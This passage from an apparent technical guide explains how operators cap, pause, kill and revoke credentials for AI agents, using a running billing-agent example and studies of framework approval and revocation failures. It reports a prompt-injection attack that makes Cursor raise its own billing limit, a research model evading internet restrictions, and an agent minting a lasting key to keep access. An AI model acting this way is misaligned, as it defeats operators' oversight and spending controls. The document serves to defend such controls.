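Rate limits do the same for model calls. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* explains that AWS's gateway for agents checks the customer's limit first and then the service's quota, so the lower of the two applies. Customers can set a separate limit for each group of callers. A request limit controls cost only roughly, because each request gets larger as the agent's conversation gets longer. Ten requests a minute might cost 10 cents early in a session and $5 later.

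### Who can raise the limit

Every limit described here is a setting that somebody can change. In 2025 a developer at the security company OX Security accidentally used up the company's monthly budget for Cursor, the programming tool from the PocketOS incident, within hours. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting* reports that the developer then found in the settings that he could raise the organisation's limit to more than $1 million, although he wasn't an administrator. The administrator received no notification.

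OX Security demonstrated an attack that starts with sending a developer a link. Clicking it puts a prompt into Cursor that makes it open the team's billing settings and enter a very high spending limit. A second link starts an endless series of requests. Neither step needs an administrator's permissions. Even without an attacker, an agent with access to the same settings could raise its own limit, perhaps because it treated reaching the cap as an error to fix.

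ITPro's article includes no response from Cursor and doesn't report a fix. A company that relies on the limit should test it by trying to raise it from an ordinary team member's account.

OX Security also criticised Amazon Bedrock for having no spending caps by default. AWS replied that this was not a security issue because customers can use quotas and budgets, with IAM permissions controlling who may change the quotas. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves customers to set up these controls. An operator who limits billing-07 to 32 processors should therefore deny the data-job role permission to request a higher quota, edit budgets or change its own policies.

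## What a kill switch stops

Spending caps are little use when an operator needs to stop an agent for reasons unrelated to money. A kill switch can cut off the model's output or the agent's run, credentials, machines or network. Products sold as kill switches differ mainly in which of these they cut off, and cutting off only one does not stop everything.

### Five places to cut

Suppose the agent billing-07 has used the wrong tax rate. At 4 p.m. on Friday, its four workers are recalculating invoices. The agent has also started a script on its own machine that emails the new invoices to 3,000 customers, one per second, through an outside email service with its own key. The script has sent 600 emails when a customer calls to complain. Sending the other 2,400 would take 40 minutes.

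The table shows what happens if an employee makes only one cut, at 4 p.m., and does nothing else until 9 a.m. on Monday.

| What the employee cuts | Remaining emails | Scheduled function | Worker cost by Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The script sends all 2,400 | Keeps working | $104 |
| The agent's run | None, if the script ends too | Keeps working | $104 |
| AWS credentials | The script sends all 2,400 | Runs, but AWS refuses its requests | $104 |
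| All five machines | None | Keeps working | Almost nothing |
| The machines' network | None, once open connections close | Keeps working | $104 |

The model provider or a gateway can cut off the model's output by refusing the agent's next call. The agent then can't choose new actions, but the orchestrator may still carry out tool requests from the last reply. The email script doesn't need a model, so it keeps running. The workers also stay on past 6 p.m., when the agent would have terminated them.

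To stop the run, the employee kills the orchestrator, which erases anything it kept only in memory, such as the conversation. The script is a separate program that can keep running after the orchestrator stops, so the employee has to kill it too.

If the employee revokes the data-job credentials, AWS refuses further requests from the agent and its workers. The workers can't save their results, but they keep calculating and costing money. The emails continue because a different issuer provided the email service key.

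Of these cuts, only terminating the machines (the four workers and the agent's own) ends the machine charges. It also destroys any results the workers haven't saved. The scheduled function survives because it doesn't run on any of those machines.

Blocking the network stops emails, model calls and requests to AWS but leaves the programs running with their memory and disks intact, which is useful if somebody wants to investigate. Removing a firewall rule on AWS doesn't necessarily break connections that are already open, though, so a program might send a few more emails.

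None of these cuts can recall the first 600 emails. The company can only send corrections, and the employee can reduce the number needed by ending the script before dealing with the workers.

### Pausing, stopping and deleting

Pausing an agent suspends its work and keeps what it needs to continue. Stopping it ends the session, although its machines and files may remain. Deleting its resources also removes the data on them.

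If the employee pauses only billing-07's orchestrator, the workers still cost $1.60 an hour. The employee can stop the workers too, but an ordinary stop clears a machine's memory. Unless the workers have saved their progress to disk, they will have to start the calculation again.

A long pause can also make the agent's information out of date. By Monday, customers may have paid invoices that the agent's conversation still lists as unpaid, and the agent's temporary credentials will probably have expired. The agent should reread the invoices before it continues.

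OpenAI paused much of its research in 2026 after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the cyber capabilities of an upcoming model, Astra, as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, a significant number of workloads remained paused until OpenAI moved them to upgraded environments. A pause made sense because OpenAI wanted to continue the work later.

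Deletion is the hardest to reverse, and it can destroy evidence. If the orchestrator's log is on its machine's boot disk, terminating the machine normally deletes the log, and the company loses its record of what billing-07 did. The employee should copy the log first, or stop the machine instead of terminating it.

### What operators expect of "stop"

Operators also plan pauses in advance. Many agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) let developers require approval before a risky action. They usually also let developers cancel a run or set a time limit.

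Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, sets out what an operator would reasonably expect from these controls:

- During a pause, no action that needs approval takes place until somebody decides.
- A rejected action never takes place.
- When a run resumes, each action takes place only once.
- After the framework reports that a run has ended, through cancellation or a time limit, no further action from that run takes effect.

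An action happens once the program can no longer undo it, for instance when the email service accepts a message. A cancelled script may therefore keep calculating without breaking the fourth rule, as long as it doesn't send anything.

The frameworks don't formally promise all of this. Khan infers it from the names of the controls and from their documentation, which, for example, describes LangGraph's approval feature as a way to pause the execution of the whole workflow. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch between expectation and behaviour, and leaves it to each framework's maintainers to say whether they are bugs. That seems fair, because someone who clicks "reject" on a refund expects the customer not to get it, however the framework schedules its work.

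*Stop Means Stop* is a preprint by one independent researcher, who also built the remedy it recommends.

### Tests on six frameworks

Khan wrote a very small workflow for each possible failure and ran it without an AI model, since these controls belong to the framework. The test program logged each action as it happened, so the log showed whether the action came before or after the pause, rejection or cancellation. Before running each test, Khan decided what would count as a failure.

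None of the six frameworks met all four expectations.

| Framework | Action runs beside a pending approval | Action repeats after approval | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
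| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | No result | Yes | No, but the timeout report comes late |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph.js is a version of LangGraph for another programming language, so the first failure appeared in four independent designs.

That failure happens because LangGraph can run several branches of a workflow step at the same time, and an approval request pauses only its own branch. LangGraph finishes the other branches in that step before it returns control to the program that takes the employee's answer, so the employee can't prevent those branches' actions by responding faster.

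Suppose billing-07's developer adds one approval request meant to cover both deleting last year's invoices and emailing the new ones. If the emails are on a parallel branch, they go out while the employee is still checking the figures. The employee finds the wrong tax rate and clicks "reject", which saves the old invoices but doesn't stop any emails.

To test which actions still run while LangGraph waits for approval, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval request. All 577 actions that were parallel to the request and in the same step ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own path. A LangGraph developer can therefore prevent risky actions from running during the pause by making each one depend on the approval.

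Repeated actions have a different cause. LangGraph's workflows consist of units called nodes, and when an employee approves a request, LangGraph reruns the whole node that made it. If billing-07 creates its four workers and then asks for approval in the same node, it creates four more after the employee agrees, and the hourly cost doubles to $3.20. Three of the other frameworks keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it. In LangGraph, the developer can prevent the repetition by putting the approval request in its own node. EC2 also accepts a token with a request to create machines and won't create a second set for the same token.

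Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote it. Python can't interrupt an ordinary blocking function that runs on a separate thread, so in all five Python frameworks such a tool finished its action after the caller had received notice of the cancellation. Tools written to hand back control while they wait stopped properly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even these tools finished their actions after being cancelled. An operator who presses "cancel" usually can't tell which kind of tool is running.

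The frameworks differed most in how they handled time limits. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late action had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the action still happened. OpenAI's library doesn't let developers set its built-in time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt. This is inconvenient, but they learn about the problem before they deploy the agent.

Khan also tested Temporal, software that companies use to make long workflows survive crashes. Temporal records each completed step, so it didn't repeat actions. While a workflow waited for approval, an action parallel to the approval step still ran, though Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest otherwise. Switching to software like Temporal would therefore prevent duplicate actions but wouldn't stop parallel actions from running during a pause.

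### Leaks with real models

These small tests show that the frameworks allow an action to leak, but a leak also requires a model that calls several tools at once. Khan first gave models ten tasks and counted how often they called a risky tool and a harmless lookup in the same reply. GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. DeepSeek's model never did when Khan ran it through the company's own interface.

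Khan then chose three tasks that tended to trigger this pattern and used LangGraph to run each one 100 times with each of four models. An action took place during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%): 133 of GPT-4o's 300, 56 of Llama 3.3 70B's, 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and none of DeepSeek's.

The experiment mainly measures how often models make parallel requests, and its 18% figure isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents leak. Khan chose the tasks and used a test workflow that put the approval request on one branch and the risky action on another. The action leaked in all 215 cases where a model produced the pattern. The results from the random workflows suggest that if the approval had come directly before the risky action, only the harmless lookup would have run during the pause. Khan acknowledges that the frequency of parallel requests is the part of the result that could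 have turned out differently.

The pattern was much rarer on more ordinary tasks. Khan ran two models on τ-bench, other researchers' set of simulated customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. The models requested an action that would need approval in 71 replies, and none of those also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to look up information in parallel and then act one step at a time. Khan calls the gap "latent" because the framework would allow a leak but the models seldom trigger one.

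That depends on the task, however. GPT-4o requested two consequential actions together in nine of its 52 replies of this kind on τ-bench. Khan also wrote five tasks that call for two actions, such as releasing a program and notifying the team, and GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks aren't unusual. In τ-bench, 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks need at least two changes to the data. Billing-07's job also calls for two actions, updating invoices and emailing them.

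Khan searched these frameworks' public bug reports for real cases and found 13. They concern repeated work, failed cancellations and confusion between several pending approvals. None describes an action that took place while somebody was deciding. Users may not notice such leaks, or the leaks may be rare. The evidence for repeated actions is stronger. Khan reported a related fault in LangGraph that can make an action run twice after a crash at the wrong moment, and several other developers reproduced it.

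Developers who rely on an approval step can check the preprint's findings by running Khan's small tests on their own version of a framework, without paying for a model.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that has to release each action before the agent's tool performs it. Each tool is enclosed in a small piece of code, called a wrapper, that handles communication with SoundGate.

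1. The wrapper sends the gate the run's identifier, a key for the action such as `email:invoice-1042`, and a note of whether the action needs approval.
2. The gate refuses the action if somebody has cancelled the run, if it has already released an action with this key in the same run, or if an employee has rejected it.
3. Otherwise, the gate releases the action immediately or, if it needs approval, holds it.
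4. If an employee approves a held action, the gate releases it. If the employee rejects it, the gate refuses all later attempts with that key.
5. The wrapper performs the action only after a release.

The framework can still run its branches in any order, but an action that reaches the gate during a pause has to wait. Lookups don't go through the gate, so the rest of the agent's work continues. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with the gate, no action leaked. The gate added about a millisecond to each action that changed data in τ-bench and didn't refuse any legitimate ones.

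A key based on the invoice number lets the gate block a repeated email without blocking emails for other invoices. If the wrapper created a new key for every attempt, the gate couldn't detect repeats. If it used `email:invoice` for all 3,000 customers, the gate would release the first email and block the other 2,999 as duplicates.

Khan used mathematical proofs to check a model of the gate's rules and then compared the model with the actual program over 12 million operations. This uncovered two faults. In one, the program could release the same held action twice if the agent resubmitted it without asking for approval.

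All of this depends on what computer security calls complete mediation: every action has to pass through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool runs without permission and nobody gets an error message. Khan therefore also tested the gate with operating system restrictions that let the agent's programs connect only to the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with a network error the first time it tries to reach anything else. Further restrictions cover files and communication between programs on the same machine.

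Billing-07 would violate the condition in several ways. The agent has a shell and the data-job credentials, so it can send a command to EC2 without using a wrapped tool. Network restrictions on its own machine would prevent that, but they wouldn't cover the four workers, which are separate machines with the same role, or the function, which runs on AWS's machines. If the employee cancels the run at the gate, the gate blocks the agent's next email, but the workers keep writing to the storage bucket.

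The gate also can't control an approved action after releasing it. If the employee approves one command that sends all 3,000 emails, the gate can't stop the command after the first 600. A wrapper that requests approval for each email could be cancelled halfway, but approving every email would be impractical. The operator could instead have the employee approve a sample, then let the gate release the rest one at a time while checking for cancellation.

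If the gate fails, the wrapper has to refuse every action. An outage then stops legitimate work too, but that is usually better than letting an agent send invoices with no working way to stop it.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI uses a similar check for the model's output. On 9 November 2026 it announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping the jobs in its research infrastructure that use models, including training, evaluation and data processing. Customers can't use it to stop their own agents.

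*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how OpenAI's kill switch works. When a researcher starts a job, the job's program requests an identifier from Control Room and sends it with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends the identifier to Control Room, and the engine rejects the job's later requests. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough, for every job that involves agents.

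OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because it has many research programs that change often, while all requests for output pass through a few engines. This makes complete mediation much easier, but not automatic. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

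One order covers every model and engine the job uses, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If sub-agents use the same identifier, they lose access too. The job's program may keep running, but it can't get any more model output. Control Room makes the first cut in the earlier table, which would not have stopped the email script or the workers.

Output stops at most 35 seconds after the instruction to stop. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as measuring this from when Control Room receives the instruction to when the job can make no further progress. OpenAI's *Control Room* also describes the limit as 35 seconds from a decision to intervene, but the two limits are the same only if somebody sends the instruction immediately.

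The delay comes from caching. The engines handle so many requests that they reuse recent permissions instead of checking permission for each one. An engine that has just confirmed a job's permission presumably keeps accepting that job's requests until the cached permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

In 35 seconds, the DN42 agent would spend only $2.64 at its average rate of $272 an hour. But a destructive action can finish in less time than that. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database in nine seconds.

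The time before the order is likely to be longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its systems flag a concern, according to Help Net Security. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that responders then have 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, or they must pause the activity. If these periods run one after the other and both are used in full, an hour passes before the 35 seconds begin. OpenAI wants to automate shutdowns for severe problems, and The Insider reports that a monitoring model can already send Control Room a stop order itself.

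In September, an OpenAI research model in training found a way around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and employees stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying there was confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Control Room lets employees stop a run more quickly once they've decided to, but it can't resolve confusion about whether the run should stop.

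If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests until it is working again, so an attacker can't keep a job running by disabling Control Room. But a fault in that one service can also interrupt a lot of research. When OpenAI announced the system, this safeguard applied to research on its most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days.

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself, and there is little outside evidence of how well the system works. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results or figures for how many jobs the system has stopped and how many of those stops were false alarms.

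An operator can build a smaller kill switch into a model gateway. Before each model call, the gateway checks the session's identifier against a list of stopped sessions. Adding `billing-07-20261002-1500` to the list would end Friday's run without affecting other agents. If 20 sub-agents share that identifier, one entry stops them all, as long as they can call models only through the gateway.

### Commercial kill switches

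Companies that want to buy a kill switch have several options, but much less information about how fast they are.

| System | What it cuts | Claimed time | Start of the clock | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Control Room | Model output for a job | At most 35 seconds | When it receives the order | None published |
| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | A request, session, agent or company account, and then credentials | None known | Unknown | None known |
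| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | Probably the agent's activity on the computer where it runs | None known | Unknown | None known |
| Nvidia's Sentry | The agent's access to anything outside its permitted area | None known | Unknown | None known |

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that makes software that connects business systems, offers the widest choice of what to stop. For billing-07, halting one request could stop an email, halting the session would end Friday's run, and halting the agent should also prevent Monday's run. Halting the whole account would also stop the support team's agents, so it only makes sense in an emergency.

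MuleSoft's switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. According to Axios, the company claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That claim needs testing with credentials MuleSoft doesn't manage. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file, and a switch that blocked only the agent's assigned credentials would have left that token working.

CrowdStrike's switch belongs to Falcon Guardian, a platform that uses a program called a sensor to find and monitor agents on a company's computers. CrowdStrike argues that a control can observe everything an agent does only on the computer where the agent runs. OpenAI, which has a different problem to solve, chose the inference engine instead. A sensor on billing-07's machine could detect the email script and could stop it if the switch can end programs. Cutting off the model's output can't stop the script.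 The four workers would need their own sensors. The company has no machine on which to install a sensor for the scheduled function, though CrowdStrike says its protection also extends to cloud services.

Nvidia launched Sentry on 28 September. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes it as hardware-level protection meant to monitor agents and quarantine any that go outside their boundaries. Sentry appears to be part of the Open Agent Safety Platform, which Nvidia announced the same day. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that this platform confines each agent to an isolated area and can use separate hardware to quarantine it.

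An agent that gains full control of its machine might be able to switch off a sensor running there, but it would have more trouble reaching a control on separate hardware. A quarantine would probably work like the network cut in the table, so programs would keep running and machines would keep costing money. It also can't confine workers that the agent has rented on machines without this protection.

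Before relying on any of these products, an operator should time it with a harmless test agent. The agent could call a model every second, start a script that writes the time to a file every second, and rent one small machine. The operator then gives the stop order and records when each activity ends. If billing-07's operator had timed a model cut this way on Friday, the last model reply might have come after 31 seconds and the last email after 40 minutes, and the workers might still have been running 65 hours later.

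## Revoking every credential an agent holds

Revoking a credential disables it before it expires. The service that receives the agent's requests refuses them, so revocation works even if the operator can't reach the agent's machine. But each service checks only its own credentials, so an agent with keys from four issuers keeps some access until the keys from all four have stopped working.

### Three ways to deny access on AWS

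Temporary AWS credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, depending on how a program obtains them. Role credentials last one hour by default and 12 hours at most. In an example from AWS, an employee assumes a role for 12 hours at 8 a.m. The company cancels the employee's sign-in at 9 a.m., but the employee can still use AWS until 8 p.m.

The company can't shorten the life of credentials that AWS has already issued, but it can make them useless by adding a rule that denies all actions, because AWS checks permissions at every request. The rule may take a few minutes to spread through AWS's systems. It can have one of three scopes.

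| What the rule denies | Who loses access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A whole role | Everyone who uses the role, now or later | Sessions of a second role that the agent has already assumed |
| Sessions issued before a given time | Everyone with a current session of the role | Sessions that start later |
| One source identity | Every session with that value, now or later | Sessions without a source identity, such as those of the agent's machines |

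Denying the whole data-job role cuts off billing-07, its four workers and its scheduled function together. It also cuts off any other agent or employee who uses data-job. If each agent has its own role, this is the best of the three rules, because nobody else loses access.

To deny older sessions, an employee clicks "Revoke active sessions" on the role's page. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, this attaches a policy that blocks every session issued up to about 30 seconds after the click, which covers sessions that start while the policy is still spreading. Legitimate users can then assume the role again, but so can the agent. If the launcher opens a new session for billing-07 a minute later, AWS accepts it. EC2 also replaces the workers' credentials before they expire, so the workers regain access within hours. The policy is better suited to stolen credentials,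 because a thief usually can't assume the role again.

The third rule uses the source identity, the fixed value that the launcher set when it opened the session.

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {
      "aws:SourceIdentity": "billing-07"
    }
  }
}
```

In a service control policy, this blocks billing-07 in all of the organisation's accounts except the management account, which needs its own policy. The block still applies if the agent has moved to a second role, and it covers new sessions until somebody removes it. To stop only Friday's run, the operator can deny the session name instead, but that name can change when the agent assumes another role.

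The source identity rule doesn't stop the workers or the scheduled function, because their sessions have no source identity. The workers could keep writing wrong invoices to the storage bucket. The operator therefore needs the source identity rule to cover any second role and a rule that denies data-job to cover everything else.

A resource's own policy can also keep access open. If the bucket's policy allows data-job to write to it, the role can still write after an employee removes its storage permission. An explicit denial on the role overrides the bucket's policy, and AWS tells customers to add a denial to the resource as well. None of these rules affects a long-lived access key that belongs to a separate IAM user, so somebody has to disable that key.

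### Azure and Google Cloud

On Azure, an agent usually acts through a managed identity, and the operator can't cancel an access token already issued to it. The operator removes the identity's role assignments instead, and the change can take about ten minutes to work. If the identity gets its permissions from a group, removing it from the group may not work for up to a day, because Azure caches the tokens that list its groups.

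Azure storage has a gap similar to the one AWS's resource policies create. A storage account has its own keys, and a program can use them to sign links that give access to files. These links work without the managed identity, so the operator also has to replace the storage keys.

Google Cloud's access tokens for a service account last an hour by default. Deleting the long-lived key that an agent used to obtain a token doesn't cancel the token. The operator has to either disable the service account, which cuts off every program that uses it, or remove or deny its permissions. Permission changes usually take effect within about two minutes but sometimes take seven or more. On either cloud, the operator can block one agent without affecting others only if each has its own managed identity or service account.

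### The last credential to fail

An agent loses access to a service when somebody revokes its credential or the credential expires, whichever happens first. It has lost all access only when the last credential has failed:

time until all access ends = the maximum, over all credentials, of min(revocation time, remaining life)

Suppose an employee decides at 4 p.m. on Friday to cut off billing-07, and all revocations start at once. The agent's token from the outside email service has 12 hours left, and the service offers no way to cancel it. The other times are also assumed.

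| Credential | Revocation time | Remaining life | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS session | 5 minutes | 11 hours | 4:05 p.m. |
| Model provider's key | 1 minute | No expiry | 4:01 p.m. |
| Code repository token | 3 minutes | 7 hours | 4:03 p.m. |
| Email service token | Not possible | 12 hours | 4 a.m. on Saturday |

The agent loses cloud access in five minutes, but its email token still works for 12 hours. Making AWS's denial instant wouldn't change that. A one-hour email token would end all access within an hour. The company could also keep the token on its own small server, which would send emails for the agent. The agent would then hold a credential for that server instead, and the company could revoke that credential in seconds.

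The email script would finish long before its token expired, so the employee should still end the script first.

The formula works only if no credential on the list can be used to create another. Suppose data-job has permission to create access keys for IAM users. At 4:04 p.m., a minute before the denial takes effect, the agent creates a key for a user called `reports`. That key never expires, and the denial doesn't cover it because it belongs to a different principal. The agent keeps whatever access `reports` has until somebody finds the key.

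Having many credentials also makes it more likely that at least one revocation fails, perhaps because an employee enters the wrong name or a provider's website is down. If an agent has 20 credentials and each revocation has a 95% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and on average one credential still works afterwards.

Real failures are often related. If one tool performs all 20 revocations and the main risk is that the tool itself fails, the revocations may all fail together. The chance of complete success is then closer to 95% than to 36%, but a failure is worse because the agent keeps every credential.

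### The order of work

The calculation suggests an order for the work. The operator first needs a complete list of credentials, because the maximum covers every one. The operator then has to block the agent from obtaining new credentials before revoking the old ones. Finally, somebody has to check for revocations that failed.

The list should include the credentials the operator gave the agent and any others the agent could find, like the token at PocketOS. Many companies would struggle to make such a list. *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026), from Akeyless, which sells credential management, describes a survey of 400 IT and security leaders in which fewer than half reported full visibility into where they store such credentials.

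Outside services may hold tokens too. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, cites the breach of Salesloft's Drift chat agent, in which stolen OAuth tokens exposed more than 700 companies in ten days. OAuth is a common standard for giving one service limited access to another. If a company uses OAuth to connect a chat agent to its customer database, the token may be on the vendor's servers, where the company can't delete it and must instead revoke it at the database.

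An operator should list the agent's credentials before an incident, because searching for them while the agent is running delays revoking them. If there is no list, it's better to block the known credentials immediately and keep searching afterwards.

The employee blocks new credentials for billing-07 by stopping the launcher from opening sessions and by denying data-job permission to create keys or assume other roles. If the employee revoked active sessions first, the orchestrator could request new credentials from the launcher and continue.

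An employee working alone should usually start with the revocations that take longest to take effect once entered. Suppose the AWS denial takes one minute to enter and four more to take effect, while the repository token takes three minutes to find and cancel. If the employee enters the AWS denial first, both credentials stop working within five minutes, compared with eight in the reverse order. If the agent is using a credential to cause damage, that credential should still be revoked first.

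The last step is for the employee to try each credential on something that used to work, such as writing a test file to the bucket. On AWS, the command that shows which identity a credential belongs to is not a useful test, because AWS allows it even when a policy denies everything. EC2 also offers a dry run, which reports whether it would have accepted a request but doesn't create a machine.

Testing for failed revocations and retrying them raises the chance of revoking all 20 credentials from 36% to about 95%. This assumes that the tests find every failure and that a second attempt, like the first, has a 95% chance of success, so each credential remains active in only one case in 400.

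### Confirmation by outcome

A provider's confirmation may mean only that it has received the order. In Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, the agents' requests pass through several tool gateways, servers that check an agent's authorisation before they pass its request to a tool. Each gateway keeps a copy of the authorisation, so a revocation has to reach all of them. The paper divides this into six stages:

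1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It places a message about the revocation in a queue.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway blocks the agent.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a fixed observation period.

Many systems could report success after the third or fourth stage. Liu and colleagues point out that the records up to the fourth stage look the same whether every gateway later blocks the agent or one doesn't. A program that reads only those records therefore can't tell whether the revocation worked.

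The test used 16 AWS machines, with eight gateways and two receivers. In the faulty condition, one receiver acknowledged and stored each revocation but couldn't forward it to its four gateways. Those gateways accepted 112 of the 225 test calls, or 49.78%, in each of 30 rounds, and a second set of machines gave the same result. The setup assigned 112 calls to those four gateways, so the percentage doesn't show how often revocations fail in practice.

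In a less predictable test, a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini worked on ten file and database tasks, and the researchers revoked its authorisation after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways denied them all. When the revocation got stuck at the receiver, the agent made 344 further calls, 145 of which changed files or data. Repeated refusals seem to have made the agent give up early.

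The researchers' monitoring program reports complete revocation only if every gateway confirms the block and separate records show no forbidden changes. If a gateway confirms late, the program still reports any action that got through. But it can check only the gateways on its list, so a forgotten one could keep accepting the agent's requests. An incomplete list of credentials creates the same weakness. The live test used only one model, and the agent completed few of its tasks, so other agents may react differently to refusals.

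### Sub-agents with more than one parent

Sub-agents may have their own credentials, so an operator who revokes a parent agent's authorisation has to decide which sub-agents should also lose access. Suppose billing-07 and the support team's agent both authorise the same sub-agent to check tax rates. If the operator cuts off every sub-agent below billing-07, the support team loses its tax checker. The operator could instead cut off only the sub-agents run by billing-07's own company, but then one that billing-07 authorised at an outside accounting firm may keep its access.

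*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) defines the correct result of revocation when authorisation from any one parent is enough. It treats authorisations as links in a network that starts from trusted operators. When somebody withdraws a link, an agent should lose access only if every path from an operator to that agent used the link. A program can find these agents by listing all the agents it can reach from the operators before and after removing the link, then comparing the lists.

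The calculation must include all withdrawn links at once. Billing-07 and the support agent both authorise the tax checker, so it keeps its access if the employee withdraws only one of those links. A system that checks each withdrawal separately against the original network would find both times that nobody loses access, even though the two withdrawals together leave the tax checker with no authorisation.

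*VERA* tested 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, running each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several parents. When withdrawals were replayed on the recorded authorisations, *VERA* preserved access in all 320 cases where a shared agent still had another valid parent, whereas cutting off everything below the withdrawn link would have removed it in every case. These workflows show that the problem can occur, but they weren't records of real revocations. *VERA* doesn't deliver the revocation to the services that must enforce it, so it would need a delivery system with the checks described above.

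A sub-agent that is offline during the revocation can present its old credentials later. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose checking a sub-agent's whole line of descent whenever it attempts an action. If any ancestor it depends on has been revoked, the action fails, even if the sub-agent's own credential looks valid. The sub-agent can continue only with a new authorisation that doesn't come from the revoked ancestor.

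The design also prevents an agent from multiplying its budget by copying itself. It divides the parent's remaining allowance between the copies. If two copies each inherited a parent's 100-unit limit instead, they could spend 200 units together. A test version made the expected decision in all 32 prepared cases. Like SoundGate, the design depends on complete mediation, and its records must include every sub-agent.

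### Work already in a queue

Revoking an agent's credentials may not stop work it has already handed to another program. Suppose the agent billing-07 has already queued 500 refunds, and a payment program processes the queue with its own credentials. Revoking all of billing-07's credentials doesn't stop the refunds, because the payment program doesn't use them.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses this by revoking an authorisation at its source, which the paper calls the root, and tracing everything that depends on it.

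1. A central record marks the root as revoked, so nobody can issue new credentials or tasks under it.
2. Every service that could carry out an action installs a block, called a fence, against work from that root.
3. Each service accounts for the actions it accepted before its fence and for any messages it has exchanged with other services.
4. A checking program compares the reports. It confirms that the work has stopped only if every service has reported and every message has been accounted for.

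In the refund example, each queued refund would need a marker linking it to billing-07's authorisation. The payment program could then refuse the marked refunds and keep processing the others. Refunds it had paid before the fence would appear in its report, but the revocation wouldn't reverse them.

A shared program needs an extra step. If the support agent has independently authorised some of the work, the payment program can continue that work only after recording the support agent's authorisation in place of billing-07's. Otherwise, work that depended on billing-07 could continue just because the program has another valid user. *VERA* determines which agents keep their access, and this step adds a check on which of their tasks may continue.

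Zhu and Wang tested the design on 17 prepared cases. In two, a controller only sent a task a cancellation request and received an acknowledgement, but a late action still took effect. In another, the central record marked the root as revoked, but the receiving service had no fence and the late action also took effect. With both the revocation and the fence, the service rejected the late action. The fence also worked after a restart and against a program with an outdated copy of the record.

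The tests ran on one local record with harmless actions and no real cloud provider. Connecting the design to real services may be the hardest part, because each service must support a fence or provide other reliable evidence. If a service does neither, the checking program reports the outcome as undetermined, even after a long wait. An undetermined result is inconvenient during an incident, but it's safer than treating a timeout as proof that the agent has stopped.

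### Credentials that need a regular signal

Another approach makes credentials lapse unless the agent's parent keeps renewing its approval. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a system in which the parent sends its sub-agents a signed message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. To use a service, a sub-agent has to present its own credential and a recent heartbeat. The service checks the signature and compares the heartbeat's time with its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact a central authority.

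If the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents' credentials soon become useless. At the recommended settings, this takes at most 40 seconds plus any difference between the clocks, because each heartbeat remains valid for 30 seconds and the interval between heartbeats is 10 seconds. Deochake measured a maximum of 39.2 seconds.

In a test with shorter settings, Deochake ran five worker agents on GPT-4o mini and stopped their parent. The workers made another 48 successful tool calls in the 11.9 seconds before their credentials lapsed. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 calls by the end of the hour.

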